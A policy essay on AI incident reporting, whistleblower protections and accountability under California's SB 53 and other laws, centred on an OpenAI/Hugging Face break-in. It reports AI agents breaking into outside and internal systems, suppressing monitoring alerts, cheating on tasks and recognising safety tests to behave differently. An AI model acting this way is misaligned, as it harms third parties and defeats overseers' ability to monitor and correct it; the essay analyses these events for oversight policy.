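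But OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the messages and internet access in May and the agents' later break-in to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, including which models took part, what they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They also agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended and how well the company had investigated it. So the investigators could say a good deal about how the agents had behaved but almost nothing about how the company had. They could not assess, for example, whether staff were right to let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, even though the alert fell within the period.

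OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the arrangement. The investigators reported that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One redacted passage was about how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators could not question that model, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the data. They warned that they could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

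The investigators published these limits in detail, so readers know which conclusions to trust and which questions remain. An outside-assessment clause like the one in OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company "may" seek external input, does not guarantee that readers will get the same information about the next incident.

### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

A defender of voluntary disclosure could fairly call the Hugging Face case a success. If the incident had met California's threshold, OpenAI would have had to send the state only a few lines and would not have had to tell the public anything. Instead, people could read a technical report, a month of updates and an outside study. Arnold and Llerena say many of the most useful questions came from the public discussion that followed, much of it among employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

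A company can choose which incidents to report. By the time OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and law enforcement knew of it, so silence would have been risky. A company faces no such pressure when the victim notices nothing. Arnold and Llerena add that companies which share information expose themselves to more scrutiny than those which don't, so they have an incentive to stay silent. Anthropic and Meta have since described cases in which their own models got into outside organisations' systems, which partly answers this worry. But Mission Local noted a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

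In the German case, the agents acted in May, but the public learned of OpenAI's link to them only months later, from reporters. SB 53 did not cover that incident either, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face found its intruder within days because it had the staff and tools, but it still needed OpenAI to tell it where the attack came from.

The American state laws would do little for the owner of a German website. A breach with minor effects would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident, and even if it did, the developer would have to report it only to a state office in Sacramento, Albany or Springfield. None of the three laws requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model has broken into. A foreign organisation is in the same position as the Kenyan resident who lives under a framework written for California, except that the organisation has already been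 harmed.

### Should reports stay few and confidential?

There are good reasons to keep some reports from the public. A full account of a break-in can show others how to repeat it, especially while the flaws remain open. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses in other companies' software, and those companies needed time to repair them. Reports may also contain trade secrets. A company that expects embarrassing publicity whenever it finds a problem may look less hard for problems. To reduce this last risk, Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine some of their reports, so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem early.

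These reasons support delay and redaction much more than permanent secrecy. Hugging Face described its incident to the public in general terms within days, while still repairing its systems, and gave attackers little to work with. California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED pointed out, so the state has accepted that the public should hear about some security failures even when the news harms the company. Once a vendor has fixed a flaw, the security argument mostly no longer applies. The trade-secret argument might justify hiding how a company trained a model, but it is hard to see how it could justify hiding that the model got out.

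Reports can be kept from the public and still be shown to its elected representatives. Lazar thought those who govern could sometimes explain themselves to such representatives in private. California's system partly allows for this, because the Office of Emergency Services may send individual reports to the Legislature. But the law leaves that decision to the office and guarantees legislators only the anonymised yearly summary. Anyone who uses Lazar's argument to defend confidential reports would want legislators to have a right to see them.

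Too many reports could also overload the office that reads them, even if every report stayed secret. METR had found months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If each attempt produced a report, a small state office would spend its time reading about trivial shortcuts and might miss the serious case. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services made a version of this argument to Mission Local, saying that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thought it strong but did not consider the work finished.

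The spokesperson is right about most cyber incidents. If criminals steal an AI company's payroll data, emergency planners learn nothing about AI, and other laws deal with the theft. But at Hugging Face, the company's own models broke in without instructions, after escaping the controls that its framework exists to maintain. A rule could, for example, require a report whenever a model gets into an outside organisation's systems without permission. That would cover the Hugging Face case but not the payroll theft or the trivial shortcut. Such events are rarer than cheating on tests, and a company would not have to decide whether the model meant to deceive anyone before reporting one.

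Arnold and Llerena also propose reducing overload by matching the reporting burden to the seriousness of the incident. Companies would have to report very serious incidents rapidly. For many others, they could send a brief notice first and the details later, or cover the incident in a periodic report. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have powers to investigate, because a short notice is useful only if somebody can follow it up. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien similarly argue in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that present laws leave policymakers without information they can act on, even when a company has to report. They want Congress to ask AI companies, among other questions, how many times in the past year a model acted outside its authorised limits and how many of those events the company disclosed to anyone.

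Only people inside the companies can now say whether incident reports tell the public what went wrong. A team at OpenAI had seen the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access by late May, but the public learned of them three months later, when the company chose to disclose them.

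## Can employees correct a false public record?

Developers write nearly everything that SB 53 requires them to disclose. According to the California Assembly committee that analysed the bill, an early version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns. So when a company gives a false account of its safety work, usually only its own staff know.

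Suppose a system card describes six weeks of tests for a dangerous capability, but the testers stopped after two. Readers couldn't discover this from the document, but any of the testers would know the claim was false. The ban on misleading statements is of little use unless a tester reports the claim to the attorney general. Whistleblower law makes reporting safer by forbidding the company to punish the tester.

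### What SB 53 protects

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 made this law more useful by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a breach of a framework is now a breach of state law that any employee can report.

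The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also gives extra protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a danger even if the company has broken no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the definition unclear. It could cover only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk, or it could also cover anyone who works on information security, because in this part of the statute a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that causes only loss of property.

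The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk, so the statute's threshold for a catastrophe applies too. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. She may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The company may not use a contract or policy to stop her, and it must inform covered employees of their rights.

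Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. An employee needs only to believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. This makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a complaint. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to identify who made a report. If the company identifies an employee and punishes her, she can sue under SB 53 only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief.

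An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other covered employees into silence.

The Institute for Law & AI puts the fines for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Tech Policy Press published a criticism that the new provisions also lack compensatory and punitive damages. However, SB 53 preserves remedies available under other state laws, and the Institute expects a successful whistleblower to receive damages.

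### An engineer who sees that the company broke its framework

Suppose an engineer maintains the servers that a large AI developer's staff use to run its newest model. The company's published framework commits it to reviewing its safeguards before it uses a model extensively in-house. Her logs show that several thousand colleagues had access to the model three weeks before the review, yet the system card states that the company followed its framework.

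She is probably not a covered employee, but she has seen two apparent breaches of state law, the broken commitment and the false statement about it. The general law therefore protects her if she tells her manager, a colleague with the power to investigate, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services. She would still be protected if the company argued, and the attorney general agreed, that several thousand users did not amount to "extensive" use, so long as her reading was reasonable.

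It is less clear whether an employee who isn't covered can use the anonymous channel, since the company has to provide it only for covered employees. If her employer lets her use it, the Institute for Law & AI thinks the general law would protect her there too.

Neither law clearly protects her if she sends the logs to a newspaper, posts them online or gives them to an outside evaluator. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. The institute also doubts whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

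The engineer can report the false statement to the attorney general, but she cannot safely correct it in public. The attorney general's office can investigate and sue, but the statement stays in the system card unless the company corrects it or the case becomes public. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, anonymised and combined. The summary is only required to include reports from covered employees, so hers might not be counted. Covered employees' own reports are exempt from public-records requests.

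Her protection also depends on the wording of the framework. If the company had promised only to review safeguards "as appropriate", she would have had much less to report. If she were a contractor, neither law would protect her unless she persuaded a court that she was really an employee.

### Is the protection an illusion?

Winshell (2025) criticised these provisions in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, legislators restricted the new protections to employees in safety roles. Winshell points out that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties. Federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles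 and railways already protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

The catastrophic threshold drew criticism too. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a risk would cause.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the result as a balance. He said that companies worried about their trade secrets and bad publicity, and that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the protection unfairly. Senator Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects people who report unsafe practices that may be legal. Winshell replied that laws in other industries had done this for years. Wiener could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people involved.

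A covered employee may report a violation of the law or a danger, even one that has not yet harmed anyone. Winshell overstates one part of the case when he writes that, apart from a predicted catastrophe, employees are protected only after a safety problem has caused injury or death. The list of incidents he relies on determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he thought protection applied before or after harm occurred, and the text supports him.

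Winshell also gives little weight to the general law, which protects the engineer in the example. *More on SB 53*, a commentary that attacks the provisions from the opposite side, emphasizes this law, arguing that California already had significant whistleblower protections and that the new ones have serious side effects.

The criticism is much stronger when an employee sees a danger that breaks no rule. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government beforehand. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed a safety role and reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe, though the actual damage was limited. So "illusion" is too strong for employees who report a false statement,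 but close to fair for contractors and for people who see a serious danger short of a catastrophe.

### New York, the EU and Congress

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, general law | Any employee | Breaches of the law, including SB 53 | Government agencies; superiors; colleagues who can investigate |
| California, SB 53 | Employees in safety roles | Also catastrophic dangers that break no law | Attorney general; federal authorities; superiors; covered colleagues who can act |
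| New York, general law | Employees and contractors | Breaches of the law; substantial and specific dangers to the public | Superiors; public bodies |
| EU, whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and people connected with them, such as relatives | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employers; authorities; the public, under conditions |
| US federal bill, not enacted | Current and former AI workers | Breaches of the law; substantial and specific dangers to the public | Inside the company; the federal government |

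New York's AI law relies on the state's existing whistleblower protection, which has no mass-casualty threshold. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. An employee in New York may therefore have more protection than a colleague in San Francisco who reports the same danger. Illinois's general whistleblower law has also protected reports of substantial and specific dangers since January 2025.

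The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on a report, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. SB 53 has no equivalent. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive has protected people who make such reports from retaliation since 2 August 2026. It does not cover reports of dangers that involve no breach of EU law, and it may be of little help to an employee in California. SB 53 does not list European authorities among the outside recipients of reports, and California's general whistleblower law covers breaches of American law, so an engineer in San Francisco who told the AI Office that her employer had misled it could be taking a serious risk.

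The main proposal in Congress is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan Senate bill led by Chuck Grassley. Senator Chris Coons's office says in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter employees from approaching the government. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, consider the bill the best available because it covers any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They say a later version improved the bill by including contractors, but Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, reads the original as already covering them.

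Grassley and Coons proposed that later version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by early December. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

### Insiders who spoke in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees joined an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from taking its business out of its non-profit parent's control. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson described Anthropic as a place "where some of these former employees now work". The group replied that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed worked at Anthropic, and Fortune added the reply to its report. The following month, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. The letter was one of several sources of pressure,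 so it is hard to say how much it contributed to the decision.

In September 2026, American lawmakers called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher spoke publicly about AI escaping human control, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). One House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency", according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). The researcher changed the debate by giving a judgement about the future, not by showing that a company's document was false.

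In the Hugging Face case, the closest thing to a correction came when OpenAI's staff, with the company's permission, spoke to outside investigators, whose findings differed from the company's first account. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that one employee, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that two of the investigators worked for. About five weeks after the findings appeared, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the company's investigation of the incident.

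The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work and had failed to remove it when she asked. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* quoted the company's statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI has not published the specific evidence.

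In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two other critics of the industry (2026) note that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with outside evaluators. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it does not show the reason for the dismissals.

SB 53 might not help the three even if their account is accurate. They probably count as covered employees, but METR, a private organisation, is not on the list of people they may report to. Concerns they raised with OpenAI's executives could be protected if they were about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If a court accepted that such a report had contributed to a dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its version of events to a high standard. The three wrote in a public letter that their dismissals had made colleagues "afraid to speak".

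An earlier case shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such disputes. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

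Some insiders resign before they speak. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that David Robinson, who had previously led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, criticised the company's reliance on "trial and error" in an essay for The Atlantic. Former employees can still have money at stake. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

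### What insiders add to legitimacy

Lazar argued that people must be able to tell whether those who govern them are using their power properly. Employees can supply evidence of this that no outsider has, and a company that expects them to speak has a reason to keep its public statements accurate. But their silence is informative only if they can speak safely. If the attorney general's first summary contains no reports, the reason could be that developers are honest or that their staff are afraid to report.

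Whistleblower protection gives the public no say over the rules. An employee who reports a breach is asking the company to follow its own rules. A covered employee can also report a catastrophic danger that the rules allow, but the Institute for Law & AI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. Whistleblowers are company hires whom the public did not choose, so they do not represent the people at risk either. If the engineer with the server logs also thinks that OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far too high, she has no more power to change it than any other reader of the framework. If she works at OpenAI, she may also put her job at risk by criticising it in public.

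## Who can question the company and impose consequences?

An engineer who reports that her employer has broken its framework relies on whoever reads the report to act on it. The company is accountable only if that reader is what Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) calls a forum, a body that can question the company, judge its answers and impose consequences.

Suppose a town treasurer posts the accounts online for residents to read. That alone does not make her accountable. She becomes accountable if the town council can summon her, ask why the new roof cost twice the estimate, decide that she was careless and dismiss her. The council need not dismiss anybody, since Bovens required only that consequences be possible.

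SB 53 requires a company to describe its safety measures and to give a reason if it changes or redacts its framework, but nobody has the job of asking whether the reason is any good. The company must also publish a way for people to contact it, but it doesn't have to reply. Bovens warned that transparency is not enough for accountability, because published information may never come before a forum that examines it.

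The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that disclosure even informs people. In *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* (2006), she argued that releasing information is different from communicating it. Communicating requires addressing an audience in terms it can follow and giving it some way to judge whether the speaker is truthful. Disclosing a document requires neither, and a document can be disclosed even if nobody opens it. Specialists can learn a good deal from a system card full of benchmark results, but most of the people at risk can learn very little from it.

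In her 2002 Reith Lectures, O'Neill added that people who know the public will read everything they write have a reason to write evasively. OpenAI replaced specific safeguards with "appropriate" measures in its SB 53 framework, which is consistent with this, though rapidly changing methods could also explain the change.

Specialists can read on everyone else's behalf, which partly answers O'Neill. The Midas Project found the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex by comparing OpenAI's published documents. But OpenAI could decide how fully to answer, because a watchdog, though more expert than most readers, has no more power than they do to demand a reply.

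### What each forum receives and can do

The table shows who might act as a forum for a large AI developer in California. The row on auditors describes Illinois, where audits begin in 2028.

| Forum | What it receives | What it may ask | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Published documents; whistleblowers' reports; incident reports if the emergency office shares them | Documents and answers, by subpoena, under general investigative powers | Nothing directly, but can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
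| Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing that the company must answer under SB 53 | Nothing |
| Legislature | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027; individual reports if a state office sends them | Questions at hearings | New laws |
| Auditors (Illinois) | Evidence of the company's compliance | Whether the company met the statute and followed its framework | Nothing, though the company must publish a redacted report |
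| Courts | Evidence from the parties to a case | Questions that bear on the case | Penalties and orders |
| Press and users | Published documents | Anything, but the company need not answer | Bad publicity; lost customers |

The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but cannot impose penalties. The attorney general can sue, but is not guaranteed to see the reports. An earlier draft of SB 53 gave both roles to the attorney general, who would have run the reporting system and reviewed the reports, according to an outline by Stanford Law School (2025).

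Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the emergency office, so Hugging Face could have done so. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Companies also have some control over when they submit internal-use summaries. Under the text in AGORA, these are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies.

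SB 53 also limits who else can become a forum. The emergency office may let companies follow a federal reporting scheme instead of California's if the federal one is at least as strict, even if California would then receive no reports. Cities and counties cannot set up their own forums, because the statute overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, could not require the company to explain its framework to the city.

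Only the attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53, though safety staff can sue a company that retaliates against them. Someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary claim, such as negligence, and might use the company's framework as evidence. But that remedy comes after the injury, and a person who only faces a higher risk of dying cannot sue under the statute.

A court can fine a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, not reporting an incident or breaking its own framework. These fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

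According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The fine applies to each violation, but the statute has no rule for counting violations, so a developer that used a model for thirty days without the promised review might have committed one violation or thirty. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million.

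Small fines can still matter, but mainly when someone sues, because a lawsuit forces the company to produce documents and defend itself in public.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Her doubt was presumably about whether companies follow their frameworks, since anyone can check whether a company has posted one. She also called it "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had reached the law's threshold for reporting an incident when the law passed. Members of Congress had demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

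California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more power to get answers. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reported that his office announced an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September. At the end of that month, Bonta served a subpoena, which *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes as part of an inquiry into incidents caused by OpenAI's operations and models.

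Bonta already had some power over OpenAI. When he cleared its restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with the company that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a POLITICO report. Few attorneys general elsewhere could have obtained such terms, because few have a say in how an AI company organises itself.

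On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accused the company of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict control. He also alleged that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and obstructed his investigation. He said it answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

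But Bonta's questions did lead OpenAI to admit to his office, according to the complaint, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He is still demanding details of those incidents.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. A spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) described "an extensive and transparent effort" that included detailed technical and independent reports, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI offered its publications as evidence of good conduct, while Bonta complained that it had sent him publications in place of answers. The dispute illustrates why Bovens wanted the forum to ask the questions, since OpenAI chose what to discuss in its reports, whereas a subpoena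 lets the attorney general choose.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The older laws suit the case better because the emergency office had already decided that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. They also offer stronger remedies. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are capped at $2,500 per violation, but a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

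Bonta is therefore asking a court to judge OpenAI mainly by standards that public institutions wrote for every business. He uses the company's own promises as evidence that it misled people. Published commitments, even vague ones, are useful here because a prosecutor can compare them with the company's conduct. Bonta also relied on OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, so a defender of disclosure laws can fairly say that openness supplied part of the case. Other developers may respond by publishing less, which is a reason to make such disclosures compulsory.

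Bonta has yet to prove any of this. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, either over the break-in or over the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint that Nolan reported in February.

Other authorities have turned to general law. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a letter in which a group of state attorneys general said OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the break-in until it could show they were safe. The letter cannot force OpenAI to do any of this, but the attorneys general could sue. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the US Federal Trade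 Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over risks to ChatGPT's users. PPC Land reports that Florida's complaint has ten counts and identifies OpenAI's non-profit foundation as the publisher of the Model Spec, a document that the new state laws barely cover.

### What older disclosure laws achieved

Long before SB 53, governments required restaurants, factories and banks to publish information in the hope that they would behave better. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil found in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works when people use it in their ordinary decisions. Customers have to notice the information and act on it, and the company has to notice the change in its customers and respond. If any step fails, the company can keep publishing without changing its conduct.

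A common example is the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998. Inspectors scored restaurants and gave them an A, B or C to post at the entrance. Diners see the grade when they are choosing where to eat and can compare it with those of nearby restaurants. Owners quickly notice when customers stay away.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, found that inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene after grade cards went up in windows. The paper also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and concluded that grading had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. This made disclosure look like a cheap alternative to stricter rules.

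Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the hospital result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). After adding more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report, they no longer found the 20% effect. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before Los Angeles started grading, so admissions there were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. When the researchers applied the original method to other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

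The grades may still have helped diners avoid dirty kitchens. But scores could improve without anybody becoming healthier, and inspectors who know that a B will hurt a business may become more generous. In an earlier study, Ho found that almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A.

Better evidence for disclosure comes from drinking water. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to report on their water quality each year, and the larger ones have had to mail the report to every customer. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). They estimated that the mailing requirement cut total violations among the larger suppliers by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households usually can't switch water suppliers, so customers may be able to put pressure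 on a company even when they can't leave it.

Most people exposed to catastrophic risk from AI are in a similar position, with no way to opt out. But customers could learn from the water reports whether their supplier had broken a government limit. A reader of an AI safety framework learns only whether the company believes it has met its own threshold, which other companies define differently. Laboratories can also measure water quality, and researchers can count violations. Ho and his colleagues could correct the Los Angeles result because hospitals keep records of food poisoning. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a framework prevented, so a disclosure law for AI could fail for years without anyone being able to show it.

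Legislators are the readers most likely to act on SB 53's disclosures, so in the terms of *Full Disclosure* the legislature is the customer. But most of what legislators learned about AI incidents in 2026 came from companies, outside investigators and journalists. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues, who defend the law, ask California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

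### Whether full access still lets an overseer judge

More information would help only if the forum could understand it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that forums are starting to lose this ability with the most capable models. The paper contrasts these models with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a trained reviewer could assess it, so forcing the company to disclose it would restore oversight.

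A frontier model may recognise that it is undergoing a safety test and behave differently. Rost cites research in which models distinguished tests from ordinary use with nearly 80% accuracy. Even with the model's weights and all its training records, an evaluator might be unable to predict how it will behave in ordinary use. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem when they count centrifuges, because centrifuges can't recognise an inspection and respond to it. Tests can also show that a model has an ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one.

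The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives Rost some support, because the outside researchers relied on one of the models involved in the attack to read the records.

Rost rated six arrangements for overseeing AI on a four-point scale, with nobody else checking his ratings, and he offers the pattern only as a hypothesis. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates AI medical devices, scored very well on accountability, and the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories failed. But the agency also has legal powers and more than a century of experience, while the commitments date from 2023, so his sample can't show whether oversight fails because the models are too capable or because the institutions are too weak. He also wrote that no outside body could impose consequences on laboratories that fall short of their commitments, which looks too strong now that California has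 sued one.

Much of a forum's job is to judge people's conduct. Bonta's case concerns what OpenAI promised, which warnings its staff received and whether they stopped the tests. A judge can decide those questions from emails, logs and testimony without understanding how the model works. Most of SB 53's duties also concern conduct, such as whether a company completed the review it promised before a launch. Even Rost accepts that a regulator can order a company to shut down a system it doesn't understand.

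His argument is stronger when the question is whether a model is safe. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a forum would have had to rely on imperfect tests of the model's autonomy, but the company relied on them too. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a regulator has reason to demand larger safety margins. That uncertainty doesn't support leaving the judgement to a developer that profits from the release.

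### Auditors and government evaluators

California came close to creating stronger forums before SB 53. The California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to have yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down completely. They would also have had to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol and give the attorney general access to it. SB 53 still requires developers to keep the unredacted text, but it doesn't give the attorney general the same right of access, so the attorney general has to open an investigation and demand it.

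Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scores SB 53 on a four-level scale. The law gets a "partial" for transparency but only a "vague" for accountability, because it does not require audits, and for governance, because it creates no dedicated regulator. According to the analysis, SB 1047 had included both audits and a dedicated regulator, but politicians rejected them.

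Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, according to Mission Local. That is hard to check. The bill's audits were to begin only in 2026, so the first one might have come too late or missed the problem. But the bill would have required someone outside OpenAI to examine its safety practices, which nobody had a duty to do when the break-in happened.

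The value of an audit depends heavily on who chooses the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired and paid the firms that checked their pollution, and these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

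Illinois will have large AI developers hire their own auditors, much as the Gujarati factories did. Its law calls for independent auditors, and an audit firm with a reputation to protect may resist pressure from a client. But only a handful of developers are large enough to need an audit, so losing one as a client could be expensive for an auditor. Illinois could instead assign the auditors itself and collect the fees from developers, as in the Gujarat design.

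A government can also examine the models with its own staff. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release and has technical expertise that a state emergency office lacks. But Rost points out that it depends on the developers' cooperation. It cannot compel disclosure, require changes or stop a launch, so a company can stop answering its questions.

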